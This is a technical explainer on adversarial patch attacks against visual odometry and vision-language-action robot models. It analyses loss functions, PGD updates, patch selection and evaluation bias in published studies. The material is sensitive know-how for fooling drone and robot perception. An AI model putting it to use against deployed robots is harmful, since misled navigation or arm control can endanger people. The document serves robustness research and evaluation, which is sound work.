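This example uses three brightness values from a patch, 0.40, 0.99 and 0.62, and a step of 0.02. The slopes below are invented, and each gives the change in the loss, here a position error in millimetres, for a change in brightness from 0 to 1.

| Patch value | Slope for flight A | Updated for A alone | Slope for flight B | Sum of slopes | Updated for both |
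|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | +8 | 0.42 | −11 | −3 | 0.38 |
| 0.99 | +1 | 1.00 | +1 | +2 | 1.00 |
| 0.62 | −3 | 0.60 | −2 | −5 | 0.60 |

For flight A alone, the first value rises and the third falls. The second would reach 1.01, but clipping returns it to 1. The predicted increase in error is 0.02 × 8 + 0.01 × 1 + 0.02 × 3 = 0.23 mm. This is small, but a patch contains many values and the run has a hundred updates.

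To make a universal patch, Nemcovsky and colleagues compute the gradient for each of $N$ flights, add the gradients and only then take the sign:

$$P\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\Big(P+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_P\,\ell_i\Big),\,0,\,1\Big)$$

In the example, flight B's gradient lowers the first value more strongly than flight A's gradient raises it, so the value falls to 0.38. The error on B grows by 0.27 mm while the error on A shrinks by 0.09 mm, a combined gain of 0.18 mm. Two separate patches, one for each flight, would have gained 0.50 mm in total. A universal patch loses more of this gain when the flights' gradients for a pixel conflict more strongly.

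Summing over every flight is slow. A hundred rendered flights contain 5,900 pairs of frames, and Wang and colleagues measured 40 milliseconds per pair for TartanVO on their graphics card. At that speed, running it once on every pair takes about four minutes, and a hundred updates take about six and a half hours, not counting the time to compute gradients. *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) proposes a faster way to make universal perturbations, using stochastic gradients, each computed from a small batch of examples.

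*Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a drawback of small batches with a toy example. If one batch gives a pixel a slope of −0.01 and the next gives it +1.00, the signs are −1 and +1, so the two updates cancel, even though the slope in favour of brightening the pixel is a hundred times larger. Adding the slopes before taking the sign avoids this. But in tests on image classifiers, Liu and colleagues also found that very large batches produced perturbations that generalised less well. Summing over all the flights therefore suits a patch meant for those flights, but may work less well for a patch meant for new ones.

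### Results on the flights used for optimisation

In the in-sample experiments, Nemcovsky and colleagues optimised and tested the patches on the same flights. The table gives the average distance between the estimated and true end points, as a percentage of the distance travelled. The clean figures are the attacked errors divided by the reported multiples.

| Footage | Clean, with a black board | One universal patch | A patch fitted to each flight |
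|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered, after 10 m | 26% | 80% (3.11 times clean) | 103% (3.99 times clean) |
| Indoor, after 1.56 m | 15% | 22% (1.50 times clean) | 34% (2.31 times clean) |

TartanVO's clean error in the rendered scene is large, at 2.6 m after 10 m even with the true step lengths, whereas its drift on KITTI was about 5%. The measures and path lengths differ, but the black board may be part of the reason, because it fills a fifth of the picture and gives the flow network nothing to match. A larger clean error also lowers the multiple reported for an attack. An attacked error of 80% is 3.11 times this baseline, but it would be 16 times a baseline of 5%. The percentage of distance travelled is therefore safer to compare across studies.

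To fit a patch to one flight, an attacker needs to know in advance what the camera will see in every frame, so the 103% is best read as the method's effect under ideal conditions. The universal patch doesn't need a separate design for each flight, and in the rendered scene it still caused about 70% of the extra error that the fitted patches caused. On the indoor footage it caused only about 38% of the fitted patches' extra error, raising the average error from roughly 0.23 m to 0.34 m. Nemcovsky and colleagues attribute the weaker effect on real footage partly to the smaller patch. The rendered and real footage also differ in path length, speed and camera noise, and the experiments don't separate these causes.

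Both results are optimistic in one respect, since the search could adapt the patch to the flights that later scored it.

Random patches are a useful control because the search begins with one. Random patches and a plain white board both did slightly less harm than the black board, indoors and in the rendered scene. The rise to 80% must therefore come from the search's updates to the patch, and the shuffled copies of the universal patch rule out the mix of colours as the cause.

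Both controls are easy to beat, however, because they lack large shapes. Nemcovsky and colleagues define the patch image at the same resolution as a whole frame, but on the rendered wall it is at first only about 229 pixels wide, so several patch pixels fall on one camera pixel. If the program averages them, random noise fades towards grey, while the larger shapes in an optimised patch remain visible.

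### The 200% limit

With the true step lengths supplied, there is a ceiling on the error. Let $D$ be the distance travelled. The estimated path consists of steps with the same lengths as the real ones, so its end point $\hat p$ can't be more than $D$ from the start. Neither can the true end point $p$. With the start at zero,

$$\|\hat p-p\|\le\|\hat p\|+\|p\|\le 2D$$

False rotations don't raise the limit, because they turn later steps without lengthening them. An attack reaches 200% only if the drone flies in a straight line and the estimated path runs straight in the opposite direction.

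The rendered flights are nearly straight, which gives another way to read the results. If every estimated step is off by the same angle $\theta$ from a straight path, then

$$\frac{\|\hat p-p\|}{D}=2\sin\frac{\theta}{2}$$

An error of 103% corresponds to a constant direction error of about 62 degrees, 80% to about 47 degrees, and the 26% error on clean footage to 15 degrees. Indoors, the equivalent direction errors are about 20 degrees for the fitted patches, 13 for the universal patch and 8 for clean footage.

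The real direction error may not have been constant. If TartanVO instead added the same false turn at every step, the estimated path would bend into an arc, and a total turn of about 140 degrees, or 2.4 degrees per step, would produce the 103% error. The end-point error is the same in both cases, but a robot with the constant direction error would have a badly wrong position from the first metre, while one with the bending path would start out nearly right.

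With a patch fitted to the flight, TartanVO's estimate of the end point was on average no better than assuming the drone had never moved (100% error on a straight path) or taking steps of the correct length in random directions (about 101%).

### Whether the true step lengths help the attack

Nemcovsky and colleagues justify supplying the scale by noting that autonomous vehicles can usually estimate it reasonably well from their velocity. Supplying it also prevents a patch from causing errors in step length. A model that estimated its own step lengths might report 20 m for a flight of 10 m, which is an error of 100% even if every direction is right, and the overestimate would have no upper limit. The experiments therefore probably understate, in this respect, what a patch could do to a VO system that infers length from images.

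Using the true step lengths can also help the attacker. A model that has to estimate length might output very short steps when a patch confuses it, and its error would then stay near 100%. When the true length is supplied, every misdirected step enters the trajectory at full length.

They also make the multiples look larger. If the program used the code's default step length of 1.0 and treated it as one metre, the rendered flights, whose steps are 0.17 m, would come out six times too long. The clean error would then be about 500% of the distance travelled even with perfect directions, and a patch could hardly have tripled it.

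The dominant effect on a real robot depends on how the robot obtains the length. A patch can't change a wheel encoder's reading, but some systems infer scale from the apparent size of a known object or the camera's height above the ground. A patch that disturbed that estimate would also remove the 200% limit. Nemcovsky and colleagues report runs only with the true lengths, not with the slightly wrong lengths that a real speed sensor would supply.

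## The attacker's objective and the loss that is maximised

The results above are distances between the estimated and true end of a flight, but the search that produced the patches maximised a different quantity, the sum of position errors over many stretches of the path. An attack involves four such quantities, and papers often call more than one of them "the loss".

| Quantity | Purpose | In the attack on TartanVO |
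|---|---|---|
| Attack objective | The harm that the evaluator reports | Distance between the estimated and true end points |
| Optimisation loss | Its gradient updates the patch | RMS or MPRMS, two sums of position errors |
| Selection criterion | Its value decides which of the patches from the search to keep | RMS or MPRMS |
| Victim's training loss | It set the model's weights before the attack | Errors in flow, direction of travel and rotation |

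Nemcovsky and colleagues call the optimisation loss the training criterion and the selection criterion the evaluation criterion. "Training" here means optimising the patch. The attack does not use the loss with which Wang and colleagues trained TartanVO.

Two or more of these quantities can share a formula. Some attackers maximise the victim's training loss, which they can often copy from published code.

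### End-point error, RMS and MPRMS

All three of the position measures use the same building block. It is the distance between the estimated and the true translation over $l$ consecutive motions starting at frame $i$. With hats for the model's estimates,

$$e_{i,l}=\left\|\mathrm{tr}\Big(\prod_{t=i}^{i+l-1}\hat\delta_t\Big)-\mathrm{tr}\Big(\prod_{t=i}^{i+l-1}\delta_t\Big)\right\|$$

The end-point error of a path with $L$ motions is $e_{0,L}$. The RMS loss adds up the errors of all partial paths that begin at the start:

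$$\ell_{\mathrm{RMS}}=\sum_{l=1}^{L}e_{0,l}$$

The MPRMS loss, for "mean partial RMS", uses partial paths with every possible starting frame. It averages the errors of all those with the same length and then adds up the averages:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{MPRMS}}=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{L-l+1}\sum_{i=0}^{L-l}e_{i,l}$$

The RMS loss here is a plain sum of distances, although RMS normally stands for "root mean square". A rendered flight has 59 motions, so the RMS loss has 59 terms and the MPRMS loss covers 1,770 partial paths. The extra terms add little computation because they reuse the same 59 estimates, so the networks don't have to run again.

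A three-step path without rotation shows how the measures differ. Suppose the model's sideways errors in the three steps are +1, −1 and 0 m. The position is 1 m off after the first step and correct after the second and third, so the end-point error is 0 and the RMS loss is 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. For MPRMS, the single steps have an average error of 2/3, the two stretches of two steps have errors of 0 and 1, which average 1/2, and the whole path has an error of 0. These add up to an MPRMS loss of about 1.17.

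| Sideways errors (m) | End-point error | RMS | MPRMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.17 |
| +0.5, +0.5, +0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |

When all the errors point the same way, as in the second row, each measure is a weighted sum of the errors in the steps. The end-point error gives each of the three steps a weight of 1. The RMS loss gives them weights of 3, 2 and 1, because all three partial paths from the start include the first step, but only one includes the last. The MPRMS weights are about 1.83, 2.33 and 1.83. Over 59 motions, the RMS loss weights the first motion 59 times as much as the last, while the MPRMS loss spreads the weight far more evenly.

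The two losses also weight rotation errors differently. If the only error in a straight flight is a false turn in the first motion, the turn misplaces every position after the first step and so raises nearly every term of the RMS loss. Most of the partial paths in the MPRMS loss begin after the first frame and do not contain the turn. Over 59 equal steps, the turn adds about an eighth as much to the MPRMS loss as to the RMS loss. Maximising the RMS loss therefore favours patches that mislead the model early in the flight, while maximising the MPRMS loss favours patches that mislead it throughout.

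### The argument for maximising the reported harm

It seems odd to report one quantity and maximise another. The argument against doing so has five premises:

1. The evaluator wants to know the greatest harm that any patch within the bound can do.
2. The reported quantity, here the end-point error, measures that harm.
3. By definition, the allowed patch with the highest end-point error does at least as much harm as the patch that maximises any other loss.
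4. The search comes close to the highest value of whichever loss it climbs.
5. The flights used in the search are the flights on which the harm counts.

The search should therefore maximise the end-point error itself, and any other loss can at best do equally well. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, similarly argues that the attack loss should ideally be the one that most worsens the evaluation criterion, even if the victim model was trained on a different loss.

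The third premise is true by definition, but the others are open to challenge.

Errors that cancel are a problem for the second premise. In the path with errors of +1, −1 and 0, the end-point error is zero, although the estimate was 1 m off after the first step and a robot steering by it could have hit something there. This is a reason to report a better quantity, such as the largest error anywhere on the path, but not to maximise a different quantity from the one reported. Nemcovsky and colleagues partly deal with the problem by plotting the error against the distance travelled, which shows how it develops during the flight.

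The fourth premise fails if the end-point error guides the search poorly. The gradient of a distance depends on the direction of the existing error. If the clean estimate ends 1 cm to the left of the truth, the gradient pushes it further left, even if the model would be much easier to mislead to the right. The RMS loss uses the errors at every step, which may guide the search better, but it can fail in the same way. With sideways errors of +1, −1.1 and 0 m, both losses rise if the first error, which is useful to an attacker, gets smaller. The problem may be mild for TartanVO in the rendered scene, because the clean error there is large and the search doesn't start near zero.

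The fifth premise requires the attacker to know the flights in advance. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) criticises attacks on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements, for the same requirement. These attacks usually optimise a patch over every frame of a recorded run. A patch fitted so closely may depend on coincidences in the recording, such as two errors that add up only at that exact length of flight. A loss that covers stretches of every length and starting point should depend less on such coincidences. Nemcovsky and colleagues expected MPRMS to have this advantage on new flights, but to do worse on known ones because many of its partial paths have little relevance to the full path.

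Their in-sample results fit the second half of that expectation. On the rendered flights used for optimisation, RMS was the better optimisation loss for both the universal patch and the patches fitted to single flights. The selection criterion made almost no difference for the single-flight patches, but RMS was clearly the better criterion for the universal patch. On held-out flights, MPRMS was the better optimisation loss.

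The in-sample result gives the argument some support, because the RMS loss is closer than the MPRMS loss to the end-point error, which is the reported quantity. But Nemcovsky and colleagues never optimised a patch for the end-point error alone, so their results don't show whether doing so would have worked better than using either loss.

### Surrogate losses in classification

An image classifier's prediction is either right or wrong, so the classification error jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful gradient. Most attacks on classifiers therefore maximise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. This is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label.

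*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) shows why a surrogate loss that works for training can fail for an attack. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the classification error, so minimising it in training also limits the error. An attack maximises that bound, which can leave the error unchanged.

Their example compares two perturbations of the input to a classifier with 1,000 labels. The first gives the correct label a probability of 0.0011, another label 0.0009 and each of the others 0.001. The attack fails because the correct label still ranks first, but the cross-entropy is 6.8. The second perturbation gives the correct label 0.4999 and one wrong label 0.5001, so the attack succeeds with a cross-entropy of only 0.69. A search that maximises cross-entropy would therefore choose the failed attack over the successful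 one.

Robey and colleagues replace the surrogate with a margin, the score of a wrong label minus the score of the correct one. The margin is positive exactly when the wrong label scores higher. In the example, it is −0.0001 for the failed attack and +0.0002 for the successful one. Their attack optimises a separate perturbation for each wrong label and keeps the one with the largest margin. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it matched AutoAttack, a widely used combination of several attacks, but the computation it needs grows with the number of labels. They conclude that attackers and defenders should optimise different losses.

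The same weakness exists in visual odometry. Both RMS and MPRMS include the end-point error as one of their terms, and the other terms can't be negative, so both are upper bounds on it. A four-step path with sideways errors of +1, +1, −1 and −1 m has an RMS loss of 1 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 4 but an end-point error of 0. A path with an error of 0.3 m at each step has an RMS loss of only 3 but an end-point error of 1.2 m. A perfect search on the RMS loss would choose the first path. In the experiments the end-point error roughly tripled, so the searches avoided this extreme case, but they may still have missed more harmful patches. Unlike a classifier's error, the end-point error already has a gradient, so an attacker could try maximising it directly.

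Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, had earlier proposed a loss that is a lower bound on the task's own error. If $y$ is the correct output, $\hat y$ the model's output, $g$ the model's score for each and $\ell$ the error that the evaluator reports, their loss is

$$\ell_H=\Pr\big[g(y)-g(\hat y)<\gamma\big]\cdot\ell(\hat y,y),\qquad \gamma\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$$

The probability is at most 1, so $\ell_H$ can't exceed the reported error, and raising $\ell_H$ far enough must raise that error too. $\ell_H$ also changes smoothly with the model's scores, so it provides the gradient that the reported error lacks.

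"Houdini: Fooling Deep Structured Prediction Models" tests its loss on a network that locates a person's joints in a photograph. A joint counts as found if the estimate lies within half a head's length of its true position. The network's training loss is the mean squared error of a heat map for each joint. A perturbation can raise that error without moving the map's peak, but only the peak's position determines whether the joint counts as found. With the Houdini loss, the attack reduced the share of joints found to zero in about 100 iterations. With the training loss, it had not done so after 300, although its final perturbation was about twice as large. When the attacker wanted a particular false pose, the two losses needed almost the same amount of perturbation to move half the joints to their target positions (0.0049 against 0.0050). Much of the Houdini loss's advantage was therefore specific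 to attacks without a target.

A surrogate loss can also fail for numerical reasons. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) notes that multiplying all of a classifier's scores by the same positive number changes the cross-entropy but not the predicted labels. If the scores are large enough, the gradient rounds to zero and the sign step in PGD leaves the input unchanged. A loss built from ratios of score differences avoids this problem, and it performed best on average in the paper's tests.

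Failures like these make a model look more robust than it is. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists the usual remedies, including repeated restarts, changing step sizes and carefully chosen starting points. These improve the search but don't fix the mismatch between the losses. However, *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) found that plain PGD was as effective as AutoAttack and its own more elaborate attack on models whose training had not hidden their gradients. An attacker therefore can't assume that a better loss will reveal a hidden weakness in every model.

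### Error from the truth or from the clean estimate

A loss also needs a reference point. Nemcovsky and colleagues measure the distance from the true path. *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow* (2022) instead measures the distance between the model's outputs with and without the perturbation, on the grounds that distance from the truth measures the model's quality rather than its robustness.

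A patch can shift an estimate far from its clean value without increasing its error from the truth. Suppose a clean estimate ends 2.6 m to the left of the true end point. A patch that moves it to 2.6 m on the right shifts the estimate by 5.2 m but leaves the size of the error unchanged. A patch that moves it onto the true end point shifts it by 2.6 m and removes the error. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) warns that an attack without a target may even improve a network's predictions. An attacker who measures from the clean estimate runs that risk. The error from the truth matters more for a robot's safety, but an attacker who measures it has to know the true motion, which usually takes a simulator or a motion capture system.

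Measuring from the clean output also causes a problem at the first update, when the attacked and clean outputs are identical and the loss has no gradient to follow. Koren, Talker and colleagues, in *Consistent Semantic Attacks on Optical Flow*, therefore add a little noise to the clean flow. Their attack targets the estimated flow of vehicles, and a second loss term penalises changes to the flow everywhere else. In tests where the attack could alter only the vehicles' own pixels, this term reduced the error elsewhere by 35% on average and hardly changed the error on the vehicles. The loss can evidently include a term that isn't a measure of harm without much reducing the harm the attack does.

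### Attacking with the victim's own training loss

The clearest evidence from camera-motion models comes from Chawla, Varma and colleagues' *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Pose Estimation* (2022). They attacked SC-Depth, a model trained on video without records of the camera's true motion. They perturbed whole images rather than a patch, and computed a separate perturbation for each pair of frames.

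Bian, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Scale-consistent Depth and Ego-motion Learning from Monocular Video*, introduced the training method. One network estimates the distance to every point in an image, and another estimates the motion between two consecutive images, $a$ and $b$. From the two estimates, a program works out where each point in $a$ should appear in $b$, takes the colours it finds there, and builds an artificial copy of $a$. If the depth and motion are right, the copy resembles the real image. The training loss is

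$$L=L_p+0.1\,L_s+0.5\,L_{GC}$$

The photometric term $L_p$ compares the copy with the real image, both in colour and in local structure. The smoothness term $L_s$ penalises abrupt changes in depth, except at edges in the image. The geometry-consistency term $L_{GC}$ compares two estimates of the distance to the same point, one calculated from image $a$ and the motion, the other estimated from image $b$. It averages

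$$D=\frac{|d_1-d_2|}{d_1+d_2}$$

over the image. Estimates of 10 m and 12 m, for example, give $D\approx0.09$. The program also multiplies each pixel's photometric error by $1-D$, so that moving objects, which break the assumption of a static scene, count for less.

For their untargeted attack, Chawla and colleagues maximised this training loss. It is convenient because it needs no true motion, but a perturbation can raise it without affecting the motion estimate. It can corrupt the depths instead. If a pixel's photometric error is $p$, its two main contributions to the loss add up to

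$$(1-D)\,p+0.5\,D=p+D\,(0.5-p)$$

As long as $p$ is below 0.5, more disagreement between the depths raises the loss. The perturbation can also raise it directly by making the two images look less alike, since the loss compares the attacked images. But a false motion estimate may barely raise the loss where the scene has little texture, because the program fetches nearly the same colour from the wrong place.

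The targeted attacks used losses that depend only on the motion. Each started from the model's estimate on the clean images and changed it into a false target. The first target reversed the yaw, which is the turn to the left or right. The second reversed the forward movement, as though the car were driving backwards. The third was the inverse of the whole motion. With $R$ and $t$ for the rotation and translation that separate an estimate from its target, the losses for the first two are

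$$r_{\mathrm{err}}=\cos^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{trace}(R)-1}{2}\right),\qquad t_{\mathrm{err}}=\|t\|$$

where the trace is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries and $r_{\mathrm{err}}$ is the angle of the rotation. The loss for the whole motion is $r_{\mathrm{err}}+t_{\mathrm{err}}$. That sum adds an angle to a length, so the balance between them depends on the units.

Chawla and colleagues tested the attacks on KITTI sequences 09 and 10, which have 1,591 and 1,201 images and were not used to train the model. The table gives the relative pose error as a multiple of the error on clean images, first for sequence 09, then for sequence 10. The limit $\epsilon$ on the change to each pixel value is on a scale from 0 to 255.

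| Optimisation loss | $\epsilon$ | Updates | Rotation error | Translation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 16 | 20 | 3.11, 3.29 | 2.50, 3.19 |
| Invert the yaw | 4 | 5 | 18.46, 17.83 | 4.83, 5.75 |
| Move backwards | 4 | 5 | 3.65, 3.16 | 2.16, 2.30 |
| Invert the whole motion | 4 | 5 | 8.35, 7.75 | 1.51, 3.07 |

The yaw loss increased the rotation error more than five times as much as the training loss did, with a quarter of the permitted change and a quarter of the updates. Chawla and colleagues found that the untargeted attack grew stronger with $\epsilon$, so an equal budget would probably have widened the gap. This is good evidence that the victim model's training loss was a poor choice of loss for attacking rotation.

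The translation errors are harder to reconcile with the argument for maximising the reported harm. The yaw loss, which ignores translation, raised the translation error about twice as much as the loss designed to reverse the car's forward movement. An evaluator who reported only translation error would therefore have found a stronger attack by maximising the yaw loss.

Rotation and translation errors rise and fall together partly because the same network estimates both from the same features, and Chawla and colleagues infer that those features relate rotation to translation. The relation has a geometric basis, since a half-degree turn shifts a point 20 m away in the image about as much as moving 17 cm sideways does. A perturbation that imitates one can therefore easily imitate the other. The two also occur together in driving data, because a car can't move sideways without turning. The metric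 may contribute too. If the relative pose error is measured over several frames, a false rotation in the first misdirects the translations that follow.

The comparison can't show why the yaw loss was so effective, because it differs from the training loss in three ways. It measures motion instead of image differences, involves one network instead of two, and rewards a particular false output. Testing a loss that pushed the rotation away from the clean estimate in any direction would help to separate these effects, but Chawla and colleagues didn't do this. (Attacks on trajectory forecasts also use losses that push in a chosen direction.) The multiples also depend on the clean error, so an 18-fold increase in a small rotation error isn't necessarily worse for navigation than a 5-fold increase in a larger translation error.

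The published description also leaves the sign of the targeted losses unclear. In it, the attack maximises its loss, but an attack has to reduce the distance to a target to reach it. A program that increased the distance from the reversed yaw would exaggerate the car's turns instead of reversing them. Exaggerated and reversed turns would both raise the rotation error, so the table can't show which sign was used, though the published code might.

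### Several losses under one optimisation budget

*DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026) provides a more controlled comparison, though on robot arms. It attacks $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$, two vision-language-action models that produce movements by flow matching. Each model starts from random numbers $A$ and turns them into a short series of arm movements in ten steps. At each step, a network computes a velocity $v$ from the current $A$ and the camera images, and the program updates $A\leftarrow A+v/10$.

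The attacker places one small patch in the view of the camera on the arm's wrist. The attack objective is task failure, measured as the share of tasks solved without the patch that the robot fails with it. Running a whole task gives no convenient gradient, so every attack needs a substitute. Tae and Lee compared three:

- The action loss, from an earlier attack called UADA, is the squared difference between the final movements with and without the patch.
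- The embedding loss, from an attack called EDPA, measures how far the patch changes the model's internal description of the image and its match with the instruction.
- The velocity loss, which defines DRIFT, is the squared difference between the velocities with and without the patch at the first of the ten steps.

Each search used PGD with 500 updates, a step size of 0.01 and the same pool of 696 images. The patches for $\pi_0$ were 32 × 32 pixels, about 2% of the wrist image, except for EDPA, which used 64 × 64 patches because it had failed at the smaller size. All patches for $\pi_{0.5}$ were 64 × 64. The table gives the average failure rate over four sets of tasks.

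| Patch | $\pi_0$ | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| Action loss (UADA) | 13.2% | 30.5% |
| Embedding loss (EDPA) | 25.3% | 1.5% |
| Velocity loss (DRIFT) | 99.8% | 99.3% |

The action loss is the one closest to the robot's behaviour, yet it did far worse than the velocity loss. On $\pi_0$, it even changed the commanded movements less, by an average of 4.3% of the largest possible change, compared with 8.5% for the velocity loss. Both searches could choose any patch in the same 32 × 32 region, so the UADA search on the action loss could have chosen the DRIFT patch. It evidently failed to find the patches that change the movements most, which contradicts the fourth premise of the argument above.

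The variation between runs supports this reading. On one set of tasks with $\pi_{0.5}$, patches trained with the action loss caused an average of 34.7% of tasks to fail, with a standard deviation of 46.2 points over three random starts. These figures would result if one run broke every task and the other two almost none. The action loss may therefore be able to produce a very strong patch, but a single search won't reliably find it.

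Tae and Lee also summed the velocity differences over more of the early steps, which weakened the attack on $\pi_0$ from 99.8% with one step to 77.5% with three and 79.7% with five. They attribute the drop to conflicting gradients. The gradients for the first and last of the ten steps had a cosine of about −0.35, so they pointed partly in opposite directions. If two gradients of equal length have that cosine, their sum is 57% as long as it would be if they pointed the same way.

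PCGrad, a method that removes the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them, raised failures from 77% to 100% with five steps, but only from 14.9% to 30.9% with all ten. Conflict is therefore part of the explanation, but probably not all of it. With five steps the combined gradient kept 88% of its possible length, and length does not affect PGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient component. The later steps may also draw the search towards patches that do little harm, since patches optimised for any one of the last four steps alone caused almost no failures.

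An equal number of updates doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Each update requires all ten steps with the action loss but only one with the velocity loss, so the action loss received more computation. On the other hand, Tae and Lee wrote their own versions of the competing attacks and ran them with DRIFT's step size, which may not suit those attacks.

The RMS loss for visual odometry is also a sum over steps, so its gradients could conflict in the same way. The conflict is probably weaker because consecutive partial paths share almost all their motions, whereas the ten steps in $\pi_0$ start from different numbers. Nemcovsky and colleagues don't report how closely the gradients for different partial paths align, although their method already computes everything needed to measure this.

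## Choosing the strongest patch on held-out data

A search of a hundred updates produces a hundred patches, and the last one isn't always the most harmful. One reason is the fixed step size. If the loss is highest when a patch value is 0.51, and the value moves by 0.02 at a time, it can jump back and forth between 0.50 and 0.52. All the values in the patch move at once, so their overshoots can add up and lower the loss. Another reason is that the search maximizes the MPRMS loss, but the evaluation measures end-point error, and an update that raises the loss can reduce the error.

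Over-fitting is also a problem if the patch is meant for new flights, because later updates may exploit details of the flights in the search that other flights don't share. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) shows a similar effect with a classifier whose settings were tuned on 1,000 artificial data sets of 64 points each. On average, the score being optimised improved throughout the tuning, but the error on new data fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

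Nemcovsky and colleagues therefore score every patch. After update $k$, their program inserts the new patch $P_k$ into a set of evaluation flights, runs TartanVO on them and adds up the selection criterion:

$$S_k=\sum_{j=1}^{N_{\mathrm{eval}}}\ell_{\mathrm{eval}}(P_k,\ \text{flight } j)$$

If $S_k$ is higher than any earlier score, the program stores the patch. After the last update it returns the stored patch. The scores don't affect the search, which continues from the current patch even when the stored one is better.

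Scoring a patch needs no gradients, so the selection criterion doesn't have to be differentiable. An attacker could select by end-point error, or by whether the drone would have hit a wall. Nemcovsky and colleagues consider only RMS and MPRMS. When they fit a patch to a single flight, that flight also serves as the evaluation set, and the program keeps the highest-scoring patch found during the search.

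### Training, evaluation and test flights

A fair test of a universal patch needs three separate sets of flights. Researchers compute gradients on the training set, use the evaluation set to choose which patch to keep, and report the error on the test set. The table gives an invented example, with average end-point error as a percentage of distance travelled.

| Patch | Training flights | Evaluation flights | Test flights |
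|---|---|---|---|
| After update 60 | 70% | 64% | 62% |
| After update 80 | 76% | 66% | 61% |
| After update 100 | 79% | 63% | 58% |

The program keeps the patch from update 80, and the figure to report is 61%, its result on the test flights. The 76% partly reflects how closely the patch fits the training flights, and the 66% is the score used to select it. The patch from update 60 did slightly better on the test flights, but switching to it for that reason would use the test set as a second evaluation set.

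### How much selection inflates a score

The winning evaluation score is optimistic even though the search never computed a gradient on the evaluation flights. Suppose 100 patches are equally harmful, and each one's score is its true strength plus independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The patch with the highest score is then only the luckiest. With $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ for the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable, the best of $n$ scores lies above the true strength by an average of

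$$\sigma\, n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

For $n=100$ candidates, a polynomial approximation in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives an expected excess over the mean of about $2.5\,\sigma$. The excess grows slowly with $n$ and is already $1.5\,\sigma$ for ten candidates.

For example, if the end-point errors of individual flights have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an average over ten flights has a standard deviation of 10/√10 ≈ 3.2 points. The highest-scoring of 100 equally good patches would then score about 8 points too high. With five evaluation flights, this overestimate would be about 11 points.

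The patches from one search aren't independent, however. Each differs from the one before by a single small step, and the program scores all of them on the same flights. If one of those flights happens to be easy to disrupt, every score rises and the ranking stays the same. If every pair of scores has the same correlation $\rho$, only the part of the noise that the patches don't share affects the choice, and the excess becomes

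$$2.5\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

At a correlation of 0.9, the 8 points in the example shrink to about 2.5. Using a single value of $\rho$ is a simplification, since patches far apart in the search are less alike than neighbours. The earliest patches are also probably weaker, so fewer than 100 have a real chance of being chosen. Nemcovsky and colleagues don't report the evaluation scores, so the size of the bias in their search is unknown.

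A separate test set removes this bias from the reported figure, because luck on the evaluation flights doesn't help a patch on flights that weren't used to choose it. But if noise makes the program keep a weaker patch, the test result measures that patch fairly and understates the strength of the best patch the search found.

Cawley and Talbot measured the bias that arises without this separation. On 13 standard data sets, they compared tuning a classifier's two settings once on all the data with tuning them separately within each split. Tuning on all the data lowered the measured error on every data set, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. This bias was often as large as the differences between competing methods. They also tested a related shortcut, which uses the median settings from the first five splits for all the others, and found that it biased results in a method's favour more when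 the method's selection criterion was noisier. Comparing attacks by their selection scores could therefore favour the attack with the least reliable selection.

The figures for visual odometry still contain some selection bias, though probably not much. Nemcovsky and colleagues tried four combinations of optimisation loss and selection criterion, and they report the best result on the test flights. The best of four equally good, independent results is on average about one standard deviation too high. That standard deviation would be about 1 point in the rendered example above, because each result is an average over every flight in the set. The four results also share the same test flights, which should reduce the bias further.

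### Ten rounds with different starting points

Nemcovsky and colleagues used 10-fold cross-validation, splitting the flights into ten groups by starting point and repeating the whole procedure ten times. In each round, one group was the test set, another was the evaluation set and the other eight supplied the gradients. Each group of rendered flights held the ten from one starting point, so each round had 80 training flights, 10 evaluation flights and 10 test flights. Each group served as the test set once, and the reported error is the average over the ten test sets. Splitting the 48 indoor flights as evenly as possible would leave only four or five in each evaluation set and make selection noisier.

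Each round produces a new patch, so the average measures the method rather than any one patch. Any two rounds also share at least six of their eight training groups, so ten similar results would be weaker evidence than ten from independent experiments.

Splitting by starting point is stricter than splitting at random. A random split would have put flights from the same point, with almost the same opening frames, into both the training and test sets.

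On the rendered test flights, the best attack produced an average end-point error of 61% of the distance travelled, or 2.37 times the clean error. After 10 m, the estimate was about 6.1 m off, compared with 2.6 m without the patch. The error in the in-sample experiment was 80%, so about 65% of the error added by the patch carried over to new starting points.

On the real indoor footage, the patch raised the error to 19% of the distance flown, or 1.28 times the clean error. That is about 30 cm after a flight of 1.56 m, compared with 23 cm on clean footage. About 56% of the in-sample effect carried over to the held-out data. Nemcovsky and colleagues plot the standard deviation across flights but report no significance test, which would be useful for a difference of 7 cm.

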